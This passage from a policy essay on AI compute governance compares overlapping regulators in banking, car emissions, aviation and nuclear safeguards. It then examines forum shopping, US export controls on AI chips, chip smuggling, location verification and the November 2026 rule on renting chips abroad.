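Environmental law already grants versions of the three tripartite rights. The 1998 Aarhus Convention, which the EU and most European countries have joined, gives the public the right to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court. The United States hasn't joined, but its Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters after giving 60 days' notice. In June 2025, lawyers for the civil-rights group NAACP gave xAI this notice, saying it was running gas turbines without permits at its Memphis data centre. These laws let neighbours sue a developer over turbine exhaust, but give them no say over what it uses its chips to train.

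Rights to see compute records are much weaker. California's SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports and internal risk summaries from the state's public-records law. The US Export Control Reform Act generally keeps licence applications confidential. Trade secrets and security plans deserve protection, but an accredited group could read them under a duty of secrecy and have the right to publish its conclusions without the developer's approval.

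Industry bodies and civil society groups also lack the right to sue. Only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties, and the export-control law exempts BIS's decisions from ordinary court review. The EU goes a little further by letting companies that build on a general-purpose model complain to the Commission about its provider. A panel of independent scientists can also formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model, but in both cases the Commission decides how to respond.

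Whistleblower protection has advanced furthest. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who work on catastrophic risk for reporting serious dangers to the authorities, or using contracts to silence them. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection wouldn't cover outside investigators, such as METR staff visiting OpenAI, because they aren't the developer's employees. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers contractors and can protect them from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who go straight to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger.

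Legal rights are of little use to a group that can't afford to exercise them. Bonine (2008), in *Best Practices*, names the cost of going to court as one of two major barriers to public-interest lawsuits, along with rules about who may sue. Investigating an AI developer is expensive even before anyone hires a lawyer, as METR's $400,000 of computing shows. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the state to pay for the weaker party's experts. For compute, the state could do this by charging developers a levy and putting the money into a fund whose managers the developers can't appoint or dismiss. The groups that drew on the fund would share a source of money, but none would have to ask the company under investigation to pay.

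## What happened where regulators overlapped in other industries?

Overlapping authorities have supervised banks, cars, aircraft and nuclear material for decades, while divided oversight of AI compute is too new to have much of a record. In these industries, one authority sometimes caught what another had missed, but at other times the most lenient one set the standard for the rest.

### Two examiners for one bank

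An American bank needs a charter, or licence to do business, from either a state or the federal government. If a state charters the bank, the state's banking department and a federal agency both supervise it. The federal agency is either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. State and federal examiners both give banks a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble), which covers matters such as capital, loan quality and management. A bad rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums and block a merger.

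Banks choose their charters, so comparing the ratings that different regulators give doesn't show which regulator is stricter. If one state's banks have good ratings, its examiners may be lenient, or cautious banks may prefer that state. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by studying banks that had both state and federal examiners. After the Riegle Act of 1994, these examiners took turns at the same bank on a fixed schedule, switching every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks, regardless of the bank's condition.

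They could therefore compare each bank with itself. In simplified form, they estimated

rating = bank effect + quarter effect + *β* × *federal* + error

where *federal* is 1 if the examiner was federal and 0 if the examiner came from the state. The bank effect removes anything permanent about a bank, such as a cautious owner. The quarter effect removes anything that hit all banks at once, such as a recession. What remains, *β*, is the average difference that a federal examiner makes.

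In the 2013 working paper, which covers examinations from 1996 to 2010, Agarwal and colleagues put that difference at about a third of the typical variation in a single bank's rating over time. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades. On average, ratings worsened by 0.07 points at a federal examination and recovered by 0.05 at the state examination that followed. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

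Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made less profit when it was the federal examiners' turn, though their lending grew just as fast. Some began adjusting their books two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. This would have shrunk the measured gap between the two sets of examiners, so the true gap may be larger.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that states with a wider gap had more bank failures, and that banks in those states had repaid less of the bailout money they received in the financial crisis. For an individual bank, a gap one standard deviation wider was associated with a 40% higher likelihood of later falling to a rating of 4 or 5. But the calendar determined only which examiner visited a bank, not which states had lenient examiners, and a struggling local economy could produce both lenient examiners and failing banks. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge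 that this evidence isn't causal, and between 2013 and 2014 they softened their abstract from saying that inconsistency "adversely impacts" regulation to saying that it "may" do so.

A struggling local economy was the best predictor of leniency among state regulators. When a state's unemployment rose by one standard deviation, the gap between state and federal ratings widened by about half. States that spent more on training, or had more experienced examiners, gave banks ratings closer to the federal agencies'.

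They found no evidence of corruption, or that examiners go easy on banks that might hire them. States whose examiners often left for jobs in finance were stricter than others. I would not put much weight on that last result on its own, because they also used this departure rate, collected from online CVs, to measure how good the examiners were. Good examiners may be both stricter and easier to employ, which could hide any effect of job offers. Still, the unemployment result shows that an overseer can become lenient without anyone bribing or hiring its staff. In a recession, a national AI safety agency might similarly go easy on a developer that employs thousands of people.

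State and federal examiners once both examined each state-chartered bank in every round, but they later began taking turns. The most useful comparison for compute is between the years before and after this change. Agarwal and colleagues followed state-chartered banks for eight quarters on either side of it, alongside similar banks whose supervision stayed the same. Relative to this comparison group, the banks that switched received better ratings. They also reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital.

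The overseers were the same as before, but they were combined differently. When examiners take turns, a bank can't choose its examiner but has to satisfy only one at a time, so the arrangement is neither alternative nor cumulative authority. It did cut costs, as the law intended. The interpretation assumes that the stricter examiner had usually prevailed when both were present, which is plausible but could not be checked directly. If Harrow Point's safety agency and export office inspected it in alternate years to save money, the operator would face the stricter of the two only half the time.

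### Choosing a charter

A bank could also change its examiners by changing its charter. As Rosen (2005) puts it, a bank that picks its charter "effectively selects its regulator", which makes this a clear case of alternative authority. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, used differences in the fees that chartering authorities charge to separate the effect of switching from banks' other reasons for switching. Banks received better ratings after they switched. They also failed more often than other banks with the same ratings, which suggests that the new ratings were too generous.

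Countrywide, a giant American mortgage lender, made the best-known switch. In November 2006, American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) reported that the company planned to move $88.9 billion of assets from a national bank charter to a charter for thrifts, which specialise in home loans. The move would replace two regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, with the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Countrywide applied on 6 December and was approved by 5 March, according to the OTS's *OTS Approves Countrywide Application* (2007).

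Countrywide said it wanted a single regulator focused on housing. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the 2008 crash, found other reasons in the company's internal documents. A briefing paper described the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) as less intrusive than the Federal Reserve and noted its reputation for being less sophisticated. The chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, wrote to colleagues that the Fed "is now troubled by pay options while the OTS is not". Pay-option mortgages, a large part of Countrywide's business, let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew. The OTS had also been promoting itself to institutions that might switch regulators since its new director took over.

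The Office of Thrift Supervision's leniency also affected banks it didn't supervise. Its opposition helped delay joint federal guidance on risky mortgages by almost a year. Susan Bies, then a Federal Reserve governor, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that there was concern that strict treatment of the Fed's own banks would put them at a disadvantage against lenders outside its reach. So a lenient regulator can weaken a strict one even if no firm moves between them.

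The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was the main regulator of Washington Mutual, the largest American bank to fail. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which would have to pay depositors if the bank collapsed, was the backup regulator. A Senate investigation, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that the OTS had resisted the FDIC's examinations of the bank and at times impeded them. Agarwal and colleagues note that the failure would have used up the whole deposit insurance fund if JPMorgan Chase hadn't agreed to take over the bank's assets. The FDIC had a strong reason to be strict, but it needed the OTS's cooperation to see the files.

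The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission described the freedom to pick a regulator as "a race to the weakest supervisor", which may overstate how much that freedom contributed to the crash. Countrywide had already made many of its worst loans when it switched regulators in March 2007, so the switch can't explain those losses. An analysis in *The Final Days of the Office of Thrift Supervision* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) found modest evidence that having several regulators had not concentrated instability among the firms under the weakest one. Firms that switched around the time of the crisis also earned much the same returns as those that didn't, though few firms switched. The commission also thought that the stricter regulators had plenty of power and chose not to use it.

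Congress still abolished the OTS, in a 2010 law that also generally stops banks from switching regulators to escape a serious enforcement order. That restriction would be easy to copy for compute. A data centre could choose among certification bodies, but not while one of them was investigating it.

### How Volkswagen's cheating came out

In the European Union, a carmaker needs type approval, a certificate that a model meets the rules, from just one national authority, and the certificate is valid in every member state. Before the Volkswagen scandal, the carmaker could choose among 28 authorities, and it also paid the laboratory that did the testing. After an inquiry into emissions tests, the European Parliament (2017) noted large differences between most diesel cars' emissions during approval and on the road. It also noted that once one country had approved a car, neither the other countries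 nor the European Commission could reassess the approval.

A carmaker that wants to sell throughout the United States needs certificates from both the federal Environmental Protection Agency and the California Air Resources Board, because California has its own standards. From the 2009 model year, both agencies still certified Volkswagen diesels whose software detected the laboratory test and switched on the full pollution controls only while it lasted. Both agencies relied on much the same test, so Volkswagen could design one trick that worked on both. Backup regulators are less useful when they share a weakness like this.

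The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, exposed the problem without suspecting fraud. It expected American diesels to be clean because American limits were strict, and it hoped to use them as an example for Europe. In 2013 it paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with measuring equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW stayed within the limit on most routes. California's regulators let the team use their laboratory, where both Volkswagens passed.

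The engineers published these results in 2014, and the two agencies asked Volkswagen to explain them. The company blamed technical faults and recalled about 500,000 cars that December to update their software. California tested the updated cars in 2015 and found that they still polluted too much. The agencies then refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels, and in September 2015 the company confessed. *EU parliament urges new checks to stop emissions cheating* (2017) reports that Volkswagen had put the cheating software in 11 million engines worldwide.

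None of these bodies could have done this alone. The research group had a question and some money, and the university could measure emissions on the road, but neither could keep a car off the market. The two agencies had that power, but they hadn't run the kind of tests that would have shown them when to use it.

Europe already had much of the same evidence. In 2011 the Commission's own research centre had published road tests showing diesels exceeding emissions limits. According to the Lithuanian news site L24.lt, the Parliament's inquiry concluded that the Commission and member states had known for more than a decade that laboratory and road emissions differed, but no national authority had looked for cheating software. According to Parltrack's record of the inquiry's conclusions, no member state had withdrawn a type approval over the scandal by March 2017. Germany did order a recall, and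 its prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018.

In 2016 Germany accused Fiat of using illegal software in cars that Italy had approved. Italy disagreed, and Germany could not revoke another country's approval. Elżbieta Bieńkowska, the responsible commissioner, told the European Parliament (2018) that approval authorities had taken enforcement "very lightly". EUbusiness' *After Dieselgate* (2018) explains that the reform passed that year left each approval to a single national authority but strengthened European supervision of these authorities. The Commission can now test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers.

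Cumulative authority may not explain the better result in the United States, because the United States and Europe differed in other ways. Diesels made up about half of new car sales in Europe and only a few percent in America. Volkswagen is also one of Germany's largest employers. American officials had much less to lose by pursuing the company, and they might have been slower to pursue a Detroit carmaker.

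### The 737 MAX

Aviation authorities have cumulative authority on paper, because a country's airlines can't fly a new aircraft until that country accepts it. In practice, the authority in the maker's home country does most of the certification, and the others validate its certificate by checking selected items. Boeing's home authority, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), delegates much of the work to Boeing, whose employees check parts of the company's aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

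The FAA delegates some checks to manufacturers' engineers because it could never employ enough specialists to check everything itself. But in a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the respondents who did this work reported undue pressure.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the FAA certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 as the twelfth derivative of the 737. Its new software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS read one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could set it off. Boeing made the software more powerful late in development, and key FAA staff didn't fully understand the change. Boeing had also learned in 2012 that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS went wrong in a simulator, a delay that could have been catastrophic in flight. Some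 of the engineers who represented the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first, the FAA estimated that the aircraft might have around 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The agency told airlines how pilots should respond to a malfunction and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The public didn't see the estimate until December 2019. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later blamed mistaken assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

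After the second crash, countries grounded the aircraft in this order:

- **11 March:** China and Indonesia grounded it. The FAA told other authorities that it still considered the aircraft airworthy.
- **12 March:** Singapore, Australia and Britain followed, then the European Union as a whole, and India late in the day.
- **13 March:** Canada grounded it, citing satellite data that suggested a similarity between the two flights. The United States did so a few hours later.

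The countries that grounded the 737 MAX first knew no more about MCAS than the FAA did. They acted on public knowledge that two nearly new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off within five months. But their interests differed from the FAA's. A needless grounding would have embarrassed the FAA and hurt the largest American exporter, while other governments had less at stake in Boeing's reputation. China may not have acted on safety alone, since it was also in a trade dispute with the United States and had its own aircraft maker to promote. It still made the right decision, and its early move made it easier for others to follow.

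So overseers with independent interests can help even when they all have the same poor information. But they helped only after 346 people had died, and each country could stop flights only in its own airspace or by its own airlines. At the approval stage, dozens of approvals had depended on the FAA's work, and some of the FAA's work had depended on Boeing's. If many countries accepted one government's certificate for AI training runs, and that government relied on the developer's engineers, the system would have the same weakness.

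Foreign authorities relied less on the FAA when the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service. The FAA cleared it in November 2020. The European regulator reviewed the critical systems itself and cleared the aircraft two months later, with some extra conditions. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. It is not known how much the additional reviews improved safety, but they show that a regulator can take back work it has left to another regulator if it will accept a delay.

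### Inspecting a neighbour's uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert civil nuclear material to make them. People who propose a nuclear-style agency for AI usually have the IAEA in mind. But in the European Union, and in Argentina and Brazil, the IAEA shares this work with regional inspectorates, an arrangement closer to the Ostroms' idea of polycentric governance.

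The European inspectorate works under the Euratom treaty, which took effect in 1958. Nuclear operators send accounts of their nuclear material directly to the European Commission, whose inspectors check civil material in every member state, including France, which has nuclear weapons. For a serious breach, the Commission can take material away from an operator or put a plant under outside management. The IAEA also inspects this material in the member states without nuclear weapons and at selected civil sites in France.

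Euratom carried out its inspections without the IAEA until 1977. In 1968, a ship left Antwerp with about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate that never reached its declared destination in Italy. Most accounts say the uranium went to Israel. Euratom discovered the loss, but the public didn't learn of it until 1977. A second inspectorate might not have prevented the loss, but it would have made the loss harder to keep secret.

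Under a partnership agreed in 1992, the IAEA and Euratom reduce duplication by sharing cameras, seals and laboratory work, and by using one inspector where a second would add nothing. The agreement between them still requires the IAEA to make independent measurements and observations. Each body evaluates the data separately and reaches its own conclusion, so the IAEA doesn't have to accept a favourable finding by Euratom.

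In the 1970s and 1980s, Argentina and Brazil were rivals, and both built plants to enrich uranium outside the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Civilian presidents then opened some of these sites to visits from the other country. In 1991 the two governments created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Its inspectors come from the two countries' nuclear institutions and work for ABACC while on a mission. Each inspects plants in the other country.

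A four-party agreement that took effect in 1994 brought in the IAEA. An operator declares its material to its national authority, which reports to ABACC, and ABACC reports to the IAEA. Inspectors from ABACC and the IAEA then visit the plant, often together. They count and weigh items, take samples, and check the seals and cameras. As in Europe, the two agencies can share equipment but must draw separate conclusions.

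ABACC and the IAEA each cover a weakness in the other. Argentina and Brazil have more reason than almost any other country to notice if the other is making a bomb. But the two could agree to hide something from everyone else, and the IAEA would have no reason to accept that. If a powerful country tried to use the IAEA against one of them, ABACC could use its own records to answer a false accusation. AI developers in rival countries could inspect each other's data centres on the same principle.

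Overseers of AI compute would also have the same trouble with secrets as nuclear inspectors. In 2004 Brazil put screens around the centrifuges in its enrichment plant at Resende, saying it had to protect its technology. The IAEA negotiated for months before accepting an arrangement that let it verify the nuclear material without a full view of the machines. An AI developer would have similar reasons to hide its model's design from an inspector who works for a competitor's government.

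ABACC began as an extra check on Argentina and Brazil alongside the IAEA, but in 2011 it was accepted as a substitute for stronger IAEA oversight. That year the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, tightened its conditions for selling enrichment technology. It wanted buyers to accept an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more access to places where a country might be hiding nuclear work. Argentina and Brazil had refused to sign one, so the group agreed to accept a regional arrangement such as ABACC instead, for the time being.

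Neither Argentina nor Brazil is known to have diverted nuclear material to weapons since ABACC, their joint inspection agency, began. ABACC may deserve only part of the credit, because both governments had decided to end their rivalry before they founded it. Inspections probably helped them trust that decision. The United States and China have not decided to end their rivalry over AI.

### Comparing the cases

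| Arrangement | Authority | Independence of information | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State and federal bank examiners in every round | Cumulative | Both examine the bank | Stricter ratings |
| State and federal bank examiners in turn | One at a time, in a fixed order | Each does its own examination | More lenient ratings |
| Choice of bank charter | Alternative | The chosen regulator examines the bank | Better ratings after switching, and more failures |
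| European car approval before 2018 | Alternative | Low, with one laboratory test that the maker paid for | No authority looked for cheating software |
| American car approval | Cumulative for national sales | Low until outsiders tested cars on the road | Cheating lasted about six years, then came out |
| Approval of the 737 MAX | Cumulative on paper | Low, with most evidence coming from Boeing and the FAA | 346 deaths |
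| Grounding of the 737 MAX | Each country could stop flights in its own airspace | Low, but interests differed | Most authorities acted before the FAA |
| Euratom and the IAEA | Cumulative in states without nuclear weapons | Shared equipment, separate conclusions | No known diversion to weapons since 1977 |
| ABACC and the IAEA | Cumulative, except under one export rule | Shared equipment, separate conclusions | No known diversion to weapons |

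The cumulative arrangements did better when at least one overseer gathered its own evidence, and both alternative arrangements did badly. But the sample is small and unrepresentative. The Volkswagen and Boeing cases are famous because oversight failed, and people rarely write about products that two agencies correctly approved.

Studying only scandals can make overlapping oversight look worse than it is. Suppose 1,000 products each have two overseers and 20 of them end in scandal, while 200 products have one overseer and 8 end in scandal. Most of the scandals happened under two overseers, but the failure rate is 2% with two overseers and 4% with one. Nobody has counted the successes for cars and aircraft in a way that would let us calculate the real rates.

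The nuclear cases have a different problem. A clean record can mean either that inspectors deterred every diversion or that they missed one.

Only the banking study isolates a cause, because its examiners followed a fixed rota. Its narrow finding is that a bank's rating depended on who examined it. The study also covers mostly small, healthy banks. In 1996, average assets were $95 million for those under the FDIC and $160 million for those under the Federal Reserve. A frontier AI developer has far more money and political influence than any of them.

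Compute overseers could collect the same kind of evidence about themselves, and it would take little effort if they planned for it from the start. If several inspectorates can examine a data centre, they could use a fixed rota or a lottery to choose which of them leads each inspection. After a few years, anyone with access to the results could see whether one inspectorate was consistently more lenient than the others, which would be impossible if developers chose their inspectors.

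## Do divided overseers invite forum shopping and leave gaps?

Forum shopping means choosing the overseer or place with the most favorable rules. American banks did it by changing charters, and an AI developer could do it by moving a training run to another country.

Suppose three countries have data centres that could host the same run, and each requires safety tests, which would cost the developer $2 million, $8 million and $20 million respectively. If the developer can pick its country, it pays $2 million, so the effective standard is the laxest of the three. If all three countries' rules apply wherever the run takes place, the developer pays $20 million, provided the strictest country's tests satisfy the other two. If each country insists on different tests, the total could reach $30 million, which is more than any one country considers necessary.

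Moving also costs something. A developer based in a strict country will stay there as long as

*s* ≤ *l* + *m*

where *s* is the cost of the tests at home, *l* is their cost in the laxest country and *m* is the cost of moving. If moving costs $5 million, the strict country can require tests costing up to $7 million before the developer leaves. For the owner of a data centre, *m* is enormous, because nobody can ship the building. A developer that rents chips may only have to copy its data and sign a contract with another cloud company. A government can therefore be much stricter with data-centre owners than with their customers before anybody leaves.

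The strict country might also relax its tests to keep the business. Tran cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI start-ups expected the EU AI Act to slow innovation in Europe, and 16% said they were considering stopping AI development or moving abroad. Start-ups can easily overstate their plans in a survey, particularly while legislators are still negotiating, so this is weak evidence of how many would have left. But legislators who believe such threats may still weaken a law.

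A government can remove most of what a developer gains by moving abroad if it regulates the sale of a model instead of its training. The EU's duties apply to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the model was trained, so a developer would have to give up its European customers to escape them. This approach doesn't help with a model that a developer uses only internally, or with harm that reaches Europe from a model sold elsewhere.

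### When choice improves the rules

An overseer with no competition can demand pointless paperwork, take two years to answer an application or block a newcomer to please an established firm. If developers can go elsewhere, an overseer that behaves this way loses business and has a reason to improve. Separate overseers can also try different rules. If one country starts testing models partway through training, the others can see whether it finds anything before they do the same.

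Scholars of American company law have long disagreed about whether this kind of competition helps. A company can incorporate in any state, regardless of where it does business, and most large public companies choose Delaware. In 1974 William Cary argued that Delaware had attracted them by favouring managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose state let managers exploit shareholders, so managers who needed capital would choose a state with good laws.

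They disagreed about whether the people harmed by a bad law can make the company pay for it. Investors can at least refuse to buy the shares, but most of the people a dangerous AI model might harm do no business with the developer, so they have nothing to withhold. Competition among compute overseers would therefore probably improve what matters to developers, such as speed and clarity, and weaken the protection of everyone else. One compromise is to let developers choose among testing laboratories but not among the standards the laboratories apply. Even then, someone other than the developer should pay the laboratory, as European car testing showed.

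States shop for forums too. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, point out that the United States has led most of the successful attempts. In one long dispute, rich countries resisted efforts to address intellectual property at the UN's trade and development body. They tried to move it to a specialised agency and then to the World Trade Organization, despite protests from developing countries.

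Weaker parties also sometimes benefit from forum shopping. Campaigners against landmines got their ban by leaving the slow official disarmament talks for a new forum, which produced the Ottawa Treaty. Cihon and colleagues conclude that forum shopping can help or hurt, but that success depends on power. For compute, this dependence on power favours whoever controls the supply of chips.

### From buying chips to renting them

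The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing versions for the Chinese market that exchanged data with other chips just slowly enough to stay within the limit. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS replaced that limit with performance measures that covered the new versions.

From November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary elsewhere. A Chinese company's Singapore branch could no longer buy the chips without a licence, but it could still rent them. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had decided in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through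 the cloud was not subject to export rules, and had confirmed this in 2014. A developer that couldn't bring a chip to Shanghai could therefore legally use the same chip in Malaysia over the internet.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to cover the whole world with one rule. The AI Diffusion Rule, officially the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips almost freely, China and other embargoed countries could buy almost none, and every other country had a limit on how many it could buy.

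BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, does 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832. The limit of 790 million TPP per country until the end of 2027 equaled about 50,000 H100s, or one Harrow Point.

The rule softened the limits in two ways. Companies could apply for approval as trusted data-centre operators, and BIS explained that an approved company would have an allocation in a host country separate from the country's own. The rule also exempted small orders. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) gives the exemption as 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s.

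A worldwide rule gives developers little reason to look for a lenient country, but many countries may object to it. After protests from the industry and from American allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS did not formally scrap the rule until November 2026.

The long interval created a gap of its own, which shows that having a single overseer doesn't prevent gaps. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 restriction on Chinese-owned buyers into a different part of the regulations. Companies then asked BIS whether the restriction still applied, since the agency wasn't enforcing the rule that had moved it (Holland & Knight, 2026). On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement that had caused the confusion, BIS confirmed that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms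 advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

It also doesn't keep standards constant. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then introduced the current case-by-case review.

### Smuggling, and finding out where a chip is

Some buyers broke the rules. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and quotes one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough to fill Harrow Point nine times.

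The true amount of smuggling is very uncertain. American prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which together give a minimum. If half of all smuggling remains hidden, the total is twice the known amount, and if 90% does, it is ten times the known amount.

Smuggling is hard to detect partly because each chip passes through so many companies and countries. A factory outside the United States makes it, and it may then go to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Any of them can divert it, and most are out of reach of American police.

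CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) compares ways of checking where a chip has gone. The researchers wanted verifiable, accurate results from a method that resists tampering and can be repeated. They concluded that only two methods met all four requirements: sending inspectors, and timing the chip's reply to a signal. Satellite positioning, inventory software, video inspections and having owners mail chips to an inspector all fell short on security.

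The timing method relies on the speed of signals in optical fibre, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and gets a reply four milliseconds later, the chip can be no more than about 400 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem more distant, but can't make the signal travel faster. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server there by fibre. The method still depends on the chip's digital identity being secure, because a smuggler who copied it could have a different device answer from the approved location.

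CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. They recommend using the signals for routine checks and sending inspectors to follow up suspicious results. They also warn that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. It is reasonable to try the checks because they would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but nobody knows how much smuggling this would deter, so there isn't a good case for relying on them.

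Location checks also can't detect developers who forum shop by renting chips abroad. If a Chinese developer uses a chip in Malaysia over the internet, the chip is still where its owner said it would be, so it would pass the check.

### The rule of November 2026

Accusations against Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, involve both smuggling and rental. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that the company funnelled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

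On 16 November 2026, days after those reports, BIS announced new restrictions, which took effect on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Commerce Department was rushing to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. President Trump was also leaving for a meeting with President Xi, and he often takes action against Chinese technology before such meetings. Both motives suggest that more than the technical risk affected the timing of the restrictions, though neither makes the restrictions wrong.

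Under the first restriction, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass them on. The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction.

The second restriction concerns customers, and applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies from arms-embargoed countries, including China, or from Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. In practice that is a modest number of chips:

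| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (2024) | 36,000 | 334 |

The 758 H100s would take up about 1.5% of Harrow Point. On the assumptions used there, a developer that rented 757 would need a little over a year to pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than ten years to pass California and New York's. So the limit should prevent Chinese companies from renting a frontier-scale cluster at a single site without a licence, while leaving them room for smaller projects.

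BIS anticipated two ways around it. An operator might import the chips for a local customer and later rent them to a Chinese one, so a change of use can also require a licence. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. Or an operator with ten buildings might rent out 700 H100s in each, staying below the limit in every building while supplying more than nine times the limit in total. BIS therefore pools linked data centres, which it defines as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

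That definition will affect how companies build their networks. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Doing so may be an honest way to comply, but a company could also design its network to fall just outside the definition.

### One government acts alone

The United States closed the rental route without negotiating a common rule with the countries that host the data centres. BIS also acted without prior notice or public comment, though it is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licensing requirements and a lower status in the American export system.

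Authority under the rule is cumulative: the chips it covers need American permission as well as whatever the host country requires. This makes shopping around for a host country much less useful, at least while no other supplier offers comparable chips. A group of equals would have had to agree on the limit first, and might not have done so yet.

The affected governments responded cautiously. Singapore said it was studying the rule and did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws. Indonesia asked its industry about the likely effects. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country was prepared and would examine data centres more closely because it didn't want to become a hub for sending American chips to China. This is a kind of mutual adjustment, but the threat of losing chips makes it hard to tell whether these governments agree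 with the rule or are only complying with it.

Companies have more to lose. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom. Industry leaders in Malaysia want guidance and financial help for affected firms, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026). Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have reason to worry if BIS now thinks they broke the law.

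The rule had a warmer reception in Washington, where John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it as the end of a loophole that China had exploited for years (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

The exclusion for American companies is harder to defend abroad than the limit itself. BIS can argue that companies with parents in the United States are easier to hold to account. But a Malaysian cloud company must now wait for a licence to buy chips that an American competitor next door can buy without one. This looks like a favour to American industry, even if nobody intended it as one, and governments that see it that way have less reason to help with enforcement.

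The exclusion also shows that the rule has a narrow purpose, which is to keep computing power from China. The rule would not stop an American developer from moving a dangerous training run to Malaysia to avoid stricter safety rules at home.

### Gaps that nobody chose

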